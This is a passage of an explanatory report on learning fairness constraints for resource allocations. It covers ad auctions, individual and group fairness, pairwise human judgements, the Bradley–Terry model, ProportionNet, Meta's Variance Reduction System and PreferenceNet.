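# Learning Fairness Constraints on Allocations from Pairwise Human Judgements

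## Allocations, fairness constraints and human judgements

Advertising platforms, transplant programmes and charities all have to divide scarce resources among people. The designers of the rules for doing this usually want the result to be fair as well as profitable or efficient. They can write fairness down as a formula, or they can collect people's judgements about which divisions are fairer and train a computer program on those judgements.

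In *PreferenceNet*, Peri, Curry and colleagues (2021) asked 345 people in the United States which of two ways of showing ads was fairer, and trained an auction on the answers. Each question involved two companies advertising on a website whose users fall into two groups, with random percentages between 30 and 70. For example, the first option could show company A's ad to 40% of group one and 60% of group two, and company B's ad to 60% of group one and 40% of group two. The second could show each ad to 40% of group one and 50% of group two.

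People could reasonably prefer either arrangement. The first skews each ad by 20 percentage points, although both groups see the same amount of advertising overall. The second skews each ad by only 10 points, but always towards group two.

### Tables of probabilities

Both arrangements are allocations. An allocation specifies who receives what, or the probability that each party receives each item. If every user has one advertising slot, which may stay empty, the two allocations look like this.

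| | Ad A | Ad B | No ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arrangement, group one | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| First arrangement, group two | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second arrangement, group one | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second arrangement, group two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1. For money or land, the entries can be shares instead of chances. For a kidney, one entry ends up as 1 and the rest as 0, though if a lottery decides who gets it, the entries are fractions until the draw.

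An objective is the quantity the designer wants to maximize. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, use the sum of the advertisers' bids, each weighted by the probability that the user sees the ad. Suppose company A bids 3 cents for a user in group one and 5 cents for a user in group two, and company B bids 4 cents for either. With one user from each group, the platform maximizes the objective by showing B's ad to the first user and A's ad to the second, for a total of 9 cents.

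A constraint is a condition the allocation must meet whatever else the designer is maximising. Suppose the two users' chances of seeing ad A may differ by at most 0.2. The platform can then earn at most 8.2 cents, which the first arrangement in the table achieves. This is a hard constraint, because the allocation must satisfy it however much revenue is lost. A soft constraint only penalises violations or rewards compliance, so its strength depends on the size of the penalty or reward, which someone has to choose. If the designer deducts half a cent for every unit of difference beyond 0.2, the platform still does better by ignoring the constraint, because 9 cents less a penalty of 0.4 leaves 8.6, which is more than 8.2. At two cents per unit, ignoring the constraint leaves only 7.4 cents, so the platform complies.

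Soft constraints are common in machine learning because they fit the way training works. A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers that training adjusts using examples. A training label is the answer attached to an example, such as "acceptable" for one allocation and "not acceptable" for another. A loss function is a formula that combines everything the designer dislikes about the network's output into one number, which training makes as small as possible. A designer who wants a network to run an auction fairly can add a fairness term to that formula, as Peri and colleagues did in PreferenceNet.

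### Individual and group fairness

None of this says what the constraint should contain. One influential answer is individual fairness, the requirement that people who are similar for the purpose at hand be treated similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made it exact with two distances. The first, d(x, y), measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand; for a credit-card ad it might reflect the gap in their creditworthiness. The second, D, measures how different their outcomes are. Writing M(x) for person x's row in the table of probabilities, the requirement is

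D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

Dwork and colleagues treat this as a hard constraint and minimise the advertiser's loss subject to it. For D they consider the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows. It equals the largest gap between the two people's chances of landing in any set of outcomes. For one user from each group in the table, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2 in the first arrangement and ½(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2 in the second. The two arrangements therefore score the same on this measure, though a person asked to choose between them might firmly prefer one. (Total variation fairness, which Chawla and colleagues devised for advertising auctions, uses a closely related distance.) Dwork and colleagues also offer a version of D based on ratios. The gap between a 1% chance and a 2% chance is tiny in statistical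 distance, 0.01, but large on the ratio measure, about 0.69, because one chance is double the other.

The distance between people is harder to obtain. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, wanted it open to public debate, and conceded that justifying access to it was among the most challenging parts of their framework. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) points to an alternative from the computer scientist Christina Ilvento, which uses a human arbiter. Some such source is needed because the inequality's effect depends on the distances. It permits any allocation if every distance is 1, and requires everyone to get the same row if every distance is 0.

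Group fairness instead compares averages across groups. Its best-known version is demographic parity, which requires that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. Dwork and colleagues, who call it statistical parity, argue that it is not enough. A firm could interview the right proportion of minority candidates but deliberately pick unqualified ones, then cite their poor performance as a reason to abandon the practice. The firm would satisfy demographic parity, but the qualified candidates it passed over would have good reason to complain.

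Individual fairness has the opposite weakness, since it can hold while groups fare very differently. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. Nine in ten of its members have low credit scores, and their numbers imply that nine in ten of everyone else have high ones. A lender who shows its better loan only to high scorers treats similar people alike, yet reaches 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority. They prove that, when outcomes are compared by statistical distance and distances between people never exceed 1, the largest gap that individual fairness allows equals the "earthmover" distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance by which the members of one group would have to be shifted to make it match the other. When the groups are already similar, individual fairness therefore ensures near parity.

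A lender can satisfy both individual and group fairness by showing everyone the same mix of loans, although it can then no longer target its ads. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of Stanford course slides, therefore overstates the theorem when it presents the conflict between the two requirements as a mathematical impossibility.

### Why researchers ask for comparisons

Since the formulas leave so much open, it is natural to ask people how fair an allocation is. Many fairness researchers ask which of two options is better, although they could ask people to rate each allocation out of ten.

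One reason to ask people for comparisons rather than ratings is that they use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 4. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) describes such miscalibration as a perennial problem with numeric ratings. Comparisons also seem to be easier. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 people each, randomly assigning each participant to give numbers or pick the larger of two. They converted the numbers into comparisons to count errors the same way for both groups. Direct comparisons had a lower error rate and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, people who compared erred 17% of the time and took 84 seconds, while those who estimated erred 46% of the time and took 305 seconds.

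These tasks were not about fairness, though, and most of them had right answers. The two without right answers, rating advertising slogans and the relevance of search results, are the closest to moral judgements. For these, "error" meant disagreement among the participants, and the advantage shrank, with error rates of 29% against 31% for the slogans and 22% against 27% for the search results. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, which are also a matter of taste, favours comparisons more strongly. It found a reliability between raters of 0.77 for pairwise choices and 0.62 for rating scales.

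One drawback of comparisons is that each answer carries only one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 carries much more. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons work better only when their noise is low enough. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* proves that some methods using the raw scores beat every method that uses only the rankings, however badly calibrated the scores are. The case for comparisons is therefore practical, and it could fail for particular kinds of questions.

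### The Bradley–Terry model

A pile of comparisons is not yet a ranking, because people contradict each other and themselves. The usual tool for extracting one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single number, its strength, and turns strengths into probabilities. If options A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

where exp is the exponential function. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Zermelo first used it for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

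Suppose three allocations have strengths 1.79, 0.69 and 0, whose exponentials are roughly 6, 2 and 1. The first beats the second with probability 6/8, or 75%, and the second beats the third with probability 2/3, or about 67%. The first must then beat the third with probability 6/7, or about 86%, even if nobody has compared that pair. This follows because odds multiply in this model, so 3 to 1 times 2 to 1 gives 6 to 1.

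That is a strong assumption about consistency. Someone might usually prefer patient A to patient B because A would gain more years of life, B to C because B has children, and C to A because C has waited longest. No three strengths can reproduce this pattern, since a would have to exceed b, b exceed c, and c exceed a. The model also belongs to a family in which adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. The Stanford slides give a counterexample from academic peer review, where one exceptional paper makes a decent one look mediocre.

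The other assumption concerns noise. Given the strengths, every answer is an independent draw, as though the judge added a fresh random error to each option and picked the larger total. Near-equal options therefore produce wavering answers and lopsided pairs produce steady ones. (An older rival, Thurstone's model, assumes bell-curve errors, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually fit data almost identically.)

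People do waver in roughly this way. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) asked the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. On clear-cut pairs, hardly anyone changed their answer. On controversial pairs, people departed from their usual choice 10% to 18% of the time on average.

But the same data show that pooling everyone's answers can be misleading. In one pair, one patient would gain 10 years of life and had waited five, while the other would gain 20 and had waited three, among other differences. The answers split 53% to 47%. A Bradley–Terry model of the pooled answers would give the two patients nearly equal strengths, as if everyone were undecided. If that were so, each person's more frequent answer would have made up only about 60% of their twenty or so responses, but it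 made up 86%. Most participants had a settled view, but they disagreed with one another. A single strength per patient cannot distinguish indecision from disagreement, a difference that matters a good deal for a fairness constraint.

### What people compare, and from where

The question about the two ads concerned whole allocations, so people considered both groups' chances together. Other researchers ask whether two people, such as two defendants or two loan applicants, should get the same decision. The answers can substitute for the missing distance d(x, y) in individual fairness. In the kidney studies, people instead choose between claimants competing for one item. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes pairwise comparison as a popular way to elicit moral preferences. It gave participants three such choices and asked them to think of themselves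 as recommending future policy.

Inferring one kind of answer from another is easy but usually a mistake. Suppose 75% of people would give a kidney to patient A rather than patient B. A hospital might conclude that A should always get it, or that A should have a 75% chance in a lottery. These judgements don't show which conclusion is right, because nobody was asked to choose between allocations. They also don't show how differently the hospital may treat two patients who are almost alike.

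Fairness judgements also depend on whether the judge is a spectator, who has no stake in the allocation, or a recipient, who gets a share of it. In *Equity versus Equality* (Konow, Saijo and Akai, 2020), people divided a sum of money after a task that took real effort. Spectators favoured shares in proportion to what each person had contributed. People dividing the money between themselves and someone else chose shares between proportional and equal, and moved closer to equality once they had met the other person. A constraint learned from spectators may therefore differ from one learned from recipients. Some judgements are common to both roles, however. *Difficult Merits* (Drucker, 2025) made some people's tasks harder than others' and found that a significant share of participants in both roles compensated those with the harder task.

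People also disagree about fairness when they have no personal stake. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. One of the researchers told Science Norway that participants made a real distribution choice as a third party. Views varied widely between countries, mostly over whether inequality from luck is fair. The 345 people who judged the ads all lived in the United States.

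Using such judgements raises the questions of whether labels learned from people can replace a constraint that nobody can state, and whether the formal definitions match what people regard as fair. The answers can differ, because a network might reproduce people's choices faithfully even when no known formula fits them, or learn something cruder from choices that a formula fits well.

A third question is whether popular opinion determines what is fair, and survey data cannot resolve it. Employers in the United States used to advertise jobs separately to men and women, a practice that Chawla and colleagues recall became a flashpoint in the 1960s. If a survey at the time had found that most readers thought the practice fair, a network trained on their answers would have learned to keep the ads separate.

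## Total variation fairness in advertising auctions

Websites commonly sell their ad slots by auction. Advertisers bid to reach a particular user, and in the simplest version the highest bid wins. This can skew who sees which ads even when no advertiser acts unfairly. Suppose an employer bids 4 cents to reach each of two equally qualified software engineers. One of them has children, so a toy shop bids 6 cents to reach her and 1 cent to reach her colleague. The parent sees the toy ad and her colleague sees the job ad.

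Chawla and colleagues, who described this problem in 2019, point out that an employer can hardly correct for it alone, because the competing bids come from another industry and parental status is sensitive in hiring. Something similar seems to happen on real platforms. *ProportionNet* (Kuo, Curry and colleagues, 2020) describes research on Facebook ads for science and technology jobs. Women interact with ads more, so Facebook treats them as more expensive to reach, and a job ad meant for everyone may be shown to more men than women if its bid is low.

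Competition among the job ads themselves can also be unfair. Two people may see the same number of job ads, while one of them sees ads for much better-paid jobs.

### A limit on each ad

One remedy is to apply individual fairness to each ad separately. This rule, multiple-task fairness, comes from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento. If p(u, i) is the probability that user u sees ad i, and d(u, v) is the distance between two users on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is

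|p(u, i) − p(v, i)| ≤ d(u, v) for every ad i and every pair of users u and v.

Small differences on individual ads can add up to a large one. Suppose Alice and Bob are almost equally qualified, at a distance of 0.05, and twenty job ads compete to be shown to them. The platform shows each of ten high-paying ads to Alice with probability 0.075 and to Bob with probability 0.025. It reverses these probabilities for the other ten ads, which are low-paying. Every ad's probability differs by exactly 0.05, so the allocation satisfies the rule. But Alice has a 75% chance of seeing a high-paying job, compared with 25% for Bob.

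This can happen without any bad intent. If every high-paying employer bids a little more for Alice, a platform maximizing its income will use the full gap the rule allows on each ad. It can also happen on purpose, since an advertiser could enter the same job as ten separate ads and multiply the permitted gap by ten.

### A limit on every set of ads

Chawla and colleagues therefore proposed total variation fairness, which limits the gap for every set of ads within a category such as jobs. Writing p(u, S) for the probability that user u sees some ad from the set S, the requirement is

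|p(u, S) − p(v, S)| ≤ d(u, v) for every set S of advertisers.

The allocation to Alice and Bob fails because the set of ten high-paying ads has a gap of 0.5, ten times the limit. Entering one job many times doesn't get around the rule, because the copies form a set that must also meet the limit. Since the rule covers every set of jobs, nobody has to specify which features of a job matter. For example, it covers the set of jobs with short commutes, though Chawla and colleagues mention commute time as a feature that may be harder to articulate than pay.

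They also give a second form, which they describe as equivalent. It adds up the absolute differences over all the ads, a sum known as the ℓ1 distance:

|p(u, 1) − p(v, 1)| + |p(u, 2) − p(v, 2)| + … ≤ d(u, v).

The two forms are not equivalent. For Alice and Bob, the largest gap for any set of ads is 0.5, but the ℓ1 distance is 20 × 0.05 = 1.0. The set of high-paying ads includes only the ads that Alice sees more often, whereas the ℓ1 distance also counts the ads that Bob sees more often. If both users always see some ad, the differences in Alice's favor and in Bob's favor add up to the same amount, so the ℓ1 distance is double the largest gap. A designer could then reconcile the two forms by doubling the limit on the ℓ1 distance.

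That fix fails if slots can stay empty. The first of the two arrangements that opened this report skews the two ads in opposite directions. Its largest gap is 0.2 and its ℓ1 distance is 0.4. The second skews both ads towards group two and leaves some of group one's slots empty, and both measures are 0.2. With a limit of 0.2, the subset form accepts both arrangements, but the ℓ1 form accepts only the second.

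### Ads from different categories

Total variation fairness doesn't by itself help the parent who loses job ads to a toy shop, because it applies within one category. Chawla and colleagues had a good reason not to impose limits of this kind across categories. They imagine a "jack of all trades" who is qualified for many kinds of ads but has only one slot. Suppose there are nine categories with one advertiser each, and nine specialists who each match him exactly in one category. The credit specialist can then be no more likely to see the credit ad than he is, and the same holds in every other category. His chances add up to at most 1, so the nine specialists together see, on average, at most one ad in their own specialties. The platform earns no more than a fifth of what it could without the rule, and the jack of all trades gains nothing.

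Across categories they use envy-freeness instead. Each user names the categories they care about and must see ads from those categories at least as often as anyone else does. Within a category, total variation fairness applies to the mix of ads, meaning each ad's probability given that the user sees an ad from that category. If the parent lists jobs as her category, she sees at least as many job ads as her colleague, and a similar mix of them. If she lists only toys, she may see fewer job ads than her colleague, but the mix must still be similar.

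### What the formula leaves open

Like any version of individual fairness, the formula depends on distances that someone else has to supply. The distance of 0.05 between Alice and Bob was chosen for the example. In a follow-up paper, *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020) acknowledge that such distances may be hard to learn and that the law may bar the auctioneer from using them.

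They address this by placing the fairness requirement on the bids, so the auction does not use the distances between users. It guarantees only that if every advertiser bids similar amounts for similar users, those users will see similar ads. An outside auditor would check the bids. This division of labour is sensible, but the auditor still needs to know which users are similar, and Chawla and colleagues leave open how to audit bids and enforce fair bidding.

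The formula also leaves out what the ads are worth to the people who see them. Suppose Alice always sees one job ad and Bob always sees another, and the two jobs are identical. The gap is 1, the largest possible, and it would still be 1 if Bob's job paid half as much. Because the formula covers every set of ads, nobody has to decide which jobs are better, but harmless differences count as much as harmful ones.

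In a footnote, Chawla and colleagues say they aim to propose a model and study how notions of fairness interact with platform utility and with intuitions about what is fair. They don't recommend the formula for use, and their model is simple, with one slot per user and one visit each. So it would be unfair to fault them for not having a deployable rule, though later researchers did build the formula into auctions.

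### What it costs the platform

Chawla and colleagues measure the cost against an auction with no fairness constraint, in which the highest bidder always wins. An auction's "fair value" is the total of its winning bids as a share of the total in the unconstrained auction.

If advertisers may bid as they like, fairness can cost the platform most of the total it would earn without the constraint. Suppose there are ten advertisers and ten users, every two users are at a distance of 0.05, and each advertiser bids 10 cents for a different user and 1 cent for everyone else. The best fair allocation shows each user their keenest advertiser with probability 0.145 and each of the others with probability 0.095, so the platform keeps only 23% of the unconstrained total. If the lower bids were 9.5 cents, it would keep almost 96%, because each advertiser's bids would be nearly equal across users.

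This is why they require each advertiser's bids for two users to stay within a certain ratio, which shrinks towards 1 as the users become more alike. Given such bids, a simple auction satisfies total variation fairness. It raises each bid to a power l and gives each ad a probability in proportion to the result. With l = 1, a bid of 6 cents against a bid of 4 cents wins 60% of the time. Higher powers favour the highest bidder more strongly, so they earn more but need more closely matched bids. For ten advertisers and two users at a distance of 0.05, their theorems give these figures:

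| Power l | Permitted difference between an advertiser's two bids | Guaranteed share of the unconstrained total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 62% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 82% |

These are worst-case guarantees, and typical results should be better. Some loss is unavoidable, however. When bids can differ by 10.5%, no auction that handles users as they arrive can guarantee more than about 85%, even if it knows all the distances and only has to satisfy the weaker, ad-by-ad rule. (The proof of fairness bounds the largest gap for any set of ads. The ℓ1 distance can be twice that, so these auctions can break the second form of the definition.)

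The guarantee also gets worse as more advertisers join, because every bidder keeps some chance of winning, however low its bid. Chawla and Jagadeesan avoid this with inverse-proportional auctions. These start by giving every ad a winning probability of 1, then cut the probabilities until they add up to 1, since there is only one slot. The cuts are larger for lower bids, and an ad whose probability reaches zero drops out. In the basic version, where the cuts are proportional to one divided by the bid, the auction always keeps at least three quarters of the best achievable value, for any number of advertisers.

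But these auctions can violate total variation fairness, because dropping the low bidders can remove a whole group of ads at once. Suppose each of the ten high-paying employers bids 10 cents for Alice and 9 for Bob, and each of the ten low-paying ones bids 9 cents for Alice and 10 for Bob. The cuts must total 19. For Alice, each low-paying ad is cut by 1 and each high-paying ad by 0.9, so she sees each high-paying ad with probability 0.1 and never sees a low-paying one. Bob sees only low-paying ads. Each ad's probability differs by only 0.1 between Alice and Bob, but their probability of seeing any high-paying ad differs by 1. With the same bids, the proportional auction with l = 1 would give Alice a 53% chance of seeing a high-paying ad and Bob a 47% chance.

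Chawla and Jagadeesan show that some of this conflict is inherent. They consider a broad class of auctions that treat advertisers alike and don't rely on forecasts of the bids. When there are many advertisers, no auction in this class can protect every set of ads and guarantee more than two thirds of the value, at the same strength of fairness where their own auction guarantees three quarters. They suggest a compromise in which a trusted authority lists the sets that matter, such as jobs in one pay bracket. This reduces the loss of value but again requires someone to decide what matters.

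They also tested their auctions on bids from Yahoo's search advertising in 2002 and 2003, with search keywords standing in for users. The highest-bid-wins auction gave completely different results for at least 30% of pairs of keywords that attracted similar bids. The inverse-proportional auctions kept between 92% and 98% of the achievable value, depending on the setting. This suggests that the ad-by-ad rule sacrifices little value, but the data are old and describe keywords rather than people.

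A further complication is that real platforms take into account how likely a user is to click on each ad. Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg (2022) note in *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* that an auction must respond to differences in these likelihoods to keep a good share of the value. Two equally qualified people who click on different ads will then see different ads. The paper's guarantee in this case is that the differences in the ads shown follow the users' own preferences.

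### Bids, payments and regret

All of these auctions use formulas worked out by hand. Another approach is to train a neural network to run the auction and build fairness into the training. This requires some auction theory.

An auction applies two rules to the bids it receives. The allocation rule determines the probability that each bidder gets each item, and the payment rule determines what each bidder pays. In an advertising auction, the bidders are advertisers and the items are users' ad slots. A bidder's gain is the value of what it wins minus what it pays.

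Bidders can lie about their values. Suppose a bidder values an item at 5 dollars and a rival bids 3. If winners pay their own bids, the bidder gains nothing by honestly bidding 5 but gains almost 2 dollars by bidding just over 3. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, the bidder who honestly bids 5 pays 3 dollars, gains 2, and can't gain more by lying.

Regret is the most a bidder could gain by misreporting its value:

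regret = (gain from the best possible bid) − (gain from the truthful bid),

with everyone else's bids held fixed. In the example the regret is almost 2 under the first payment rule and 0 under the second. An auction with zero regret for every bidder, whatever the others bid, is strategyproof. Bidders then have no reason to scheme, which makes the auction easier to analyse and to use. The proportional and inverse-proportional auctions can have this property too, because suitable payments exist whenever a higher bid never lowers a bidder's chance of winning.

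In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson worked out which strategyproof auction of a single item earns the most. Kuo and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no such result was known still, even for two items and two bidders, which is why researchers turned to machine learning.

### RegretNet and ProportionNet

RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues published in 2019, uses one neural network for the allocation rule and another for the payments. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1, and each bidder pays that fraction of the value it reported for its winnings, so an honest bidder never pays more than its winnings are worth. The designers draw thousands of sets of values from a known distribution, feed them to the networks as truthful bids, and adjust the networks to make this loss as small as possible:

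loss = −(average revenue) + (penalty for regret).

To calculate the penalty, the program must find each bidder's regret, which is how much the bidder could gain by lying. It starts from a bid and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the bidder's gain, 25 times at each training step and 1,000 times in the final test. The penalty includes a weight for each bidder that grows as long as that bidder's regret persists, plus a term for the square of the total regret. The resulting auction is approximately strategyproof.

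Kuo and colleagues built ProportionNet by adding a fairness penalty of the same kind. For each pair of users and each category of advertisers, the penalty adds up the amounts by which one user's probabilities exceed the other's, subtracts the permitted distance d, and counts any positive remainder as unfairness. For Alice and Bob this gives 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 in each direction. Kuo and colleagues define fairness with the ℓ1 distance, but the penalty measures the subset form, so they train their networks toward a limit up to twice as loose as the one they state.

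It is a soft constraint, so the network can still trade a little unfairness for revenue. They tested it with up to five advertisers and six users, drawing every value at random between 0 and 1. Setting d = 1 imposes no constraint, and d = 0 requires all users to have identical chances. Some of the average revenues were:

| Advertisers and users | Myerson's auction for each slot separately | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0 |
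|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.538 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.83 | 0.865 | 0.852 | 0.830 |
| 3 and 4 | 2.12 | 2.081 | 2.011 | 2.001 |
| 5 and 3 | 2.02 | 1.906 | 1.824 | 1.767 |
| 5 and 4 | 2.69 | 2.389 | 2.271 | 2.318 |

Even complete equality reduced revenue by at most about 7%, excluding two of the larger auctions (four advertisers with six users, and five with five), where Kuo and colleagues report high regret and unfairness. But the networks' shortcomings often affect revenue more than the constraint does. With five advertisers and four users, the unconstrained network earned 0.30 less than Myerson's separate auctions, and complete equality reduced revenue by only another 0.07. Revenue for that auction size is also higher at d = 0 than at d = 0.5. These can't both be the optimal revenues, because any allocation that satisfies the stricter limit also satisfies the looser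 one.

In another experiment, three advertisers bid for four users, and all valued some users more because of an irrelevant feature, such as gender. When this premium was 1, requiring identical treatment of users who matched on the relevant feature lowered revenue only from 4.037 to 3.996. This is a weak test because all three advertisers paid the same premium for the same users, which raised the price of those slots without affecting which advertiser valued them most. In the toy shop case, only one of the two advertisers pays a premium, so equal treatment would reduce revenue more.

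### Meta's variance limits

The best-known fairness limit on a real advertising system came from a legal settlement. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, under the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta's system for housing ads discriminated by race, sex, familial status and other characteristics. A court approved the settlement on June 27. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the Act, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

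The system compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have recently seen any ad on Meta. For each group, Meta calculates its share of all the ads that this audience saw in the past 30 days, and its share of the times the ad in question appeared. Then

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|.

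If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but an ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. Dwork and colleagues considered the same statistical distance, but used it to compare two users' chances of seeing various ads rather than two audiences for one ad. Meta calculates the variance separately for sex and for race, which it estimates from surnames and zip codes. When the variance is high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users. Chawla and colleagues had considered letting platforms alter bids, but saw the drawback that this makes the platform responsible for advertisers' behaviour.

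The settlement doesn't limit every ad. It requires a certain share of housing ads to stay below each threshold, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out:

| Limit on variance | Sex, ads shown 300+ times | Sex, ads shown 1,000+ times | Race, ads shown 300+ times | Race, ads shown 1,000+ times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
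| 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

These limits apply to each ad separately, like the rule that failed for Alice and Bob, but they don't have the same weakness. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, every woman has Alice's chances, and every man has Bob's. Each high-paying ad would go 75% to women, a variance of 25%, which would break the limit. Small deviations don't add up across ads either. If women's share of each ad is between 40% and 60%, their share of any set of ads is too, because it is a weighted average. However, the limits cover only sex and estimated race, so an ad could be shown to no parents and still comply.

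Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying ads. They ran six ads, including one for a hair product and one for golf, in pairs that were identical except that one was labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on. With three audiences and separate tests for sex and race, this made 36 pairs. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 cases. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 cases even without the system. They couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system on, which makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. The drop in racial skew is still convincing, because ads as different as the hair product and golf ended up with similar audiences.

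Fairness improved with the system on, but ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the ad less. The settlement permits this because it limits only the difference between groups. Imana and colleagues instead split a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, which usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. The losses therefore reflect how Meta built its system and aren't evidence that fairness requires losses this large.

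They also criticize the settlement's terms. The settlement counts how often an ad appears, so showing it once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero. Since 19% of ads are allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race, Meta could in principle exempt the largest ones. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all the times the ads appeared. They don't show that Meta has exempted its largest ads.

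In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced the targets and named Guidehouse as the outside reviewer to check compliance. Guidehouse works from figures that Meta supplies. Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026.

The oversight covered only housing ads. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where Imana and colleagues found that it had much less effect. The audience for the hair-product ad was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when they labelled the ad as housing, and 55–60% Black when they labelled it as a job or credit ad.

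## PreferenceNet, an auction trained on labelled allocations

ProportionNet and Meta's Variance Reduction System both start from a formula for fairness. Peri and colleagues designed PreferenceNet for cases where nobody can write that formula down, but people can say which of two allocations is fairer. It keeps RegretNet's two networks, which allocate items and set payments, and replaces the formula with a third network, the scorer, which learns from labelled allocations.

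Most of the tests use synthetic preferences instead of human ones. A known formula determines the label for every comparison, but PreferenceNet is given only the labels, so the researchers can check how well the finished auction follows the formula.

### Turning comparisons into labels

Peri and colleagues compare each allocation with n others. They label it negative if it loses more comparisons than it wins, and positive otherwise.

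Suppose an allocation has a hidden fairness score of 0.6, and n is 5. If the other five allocations score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, it wins three comparisons and loses two, so its label is positive. If they score 0.5, 0.65, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, it loses four and its label is negative.

These group labels therefore depend on the comparison set as well as on the allocation. A positive label means that an allocation is better than most of those it was compared with, not that it is fair. If every allocation in a pool heavily favoured one group, about half would still be labelled positive when compared with random others from the pool. Likewise, about half the allocations in an excellent pool would be labelled negative. The labels also depend on n, because a small sample can be unusually good or bad, but the paper doesn't state the value of n.

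Using several comparisons means that one careless answer usually can't change the label. Peri and colleagues also argue that it makes the learned preference satisfactory to a majority of participants. This doesn't quite follow, because an allocation can win most of its comparisons without most people approving of it, especially if different people answer different questions. The labels also discard the margin of victory, so an allocation that wins 5–0 gets the same label as one that wins 3–2, whereas a Bradley–Terry model would give them different strengths.

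### The scorer and the loss

The scorer is a small three-layer network. It takes an allocation's table of probabilities and produces a number between 0 and 1, which should be high if the allocation deserves a positive label. Its first training set is 80,000 random allocations with their labels. Peri and colleagues say that one label is often much rarer than the other (which the comparison rule alone wouldn't cause), so they repeat the rarer examples until both labels are equally common.

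They then train the auction as in RegretNet, but subtract the scorer's output from the loss:

loss = −(average revenue) + (penalty for regret) − (scorer's output).

Training therefore favours allocations that the scorer rates highly, so the learned "constraint" is a reward that enough revenue can outweigh. Suppose the auction can earn 0.90 with an allocation that scores 0.3, or 0.70 with one that scores 0.9, with no regret in either case. The losses are −1.2 and −1.6, so training favours the fairer allocation. If every bid were ten times larger, the revenues would be 9 and 7 and the losses −9.3 and −7.9, so training would favour the less fair one. The formula has no weight to adjust for this, so quoting the bids in cents instead of dollars would weaken the constraint.

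### Labels from the scorer itself

The auction's allocations soon stop resembling the random ones used to train the scorer. For instance, an auction optimized for revenue tends to give each item to a high bidder, while random allocations often don't. The scorer may be unreliable on kinds of allocations that were rare in its training data.

To address this, Peri and colleagues sample 5,000 allocations from the partly trained auction every five epochs (passes through the training data). They label these allocations with the existing scorer, add them to its training set, and train it again. After 80 epochs, the scorer has added as many labels of its own as the 80,000 in the original set. If the auction trains for the full 200 epochs, it adds about 200,000.

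Peri and colleagues use the scorer's own labels because real labels require many comparisons. If n were 10, labelling 5,000 allocations would take 50,000 comparisons, and training the auction would require another 50,000 five epochs later. But the scorer's labels add no new information about fairness. If it wrongly labels an allocation positive, it then trains on that mistake. Peri and colleagues find that the procedure reinforces the boundary between positive and negative examples, but it would also reinforce a misplaced boundary.

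### Three formulas and a measure of compliance

The synthetic tests use three definitions of fairness. For total variation fairness, Peri and colleagues use the ℓ1 form and set the permitted distance to zero, so every user should have the same chance of seeing a given ad.

The entropy constraint requires each advertiser's ads to be spread as evenly as possible across users. For each advertiser, divide its chances of winning each slot by their total, so that they become shares p that add up to 1, and calculate

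entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

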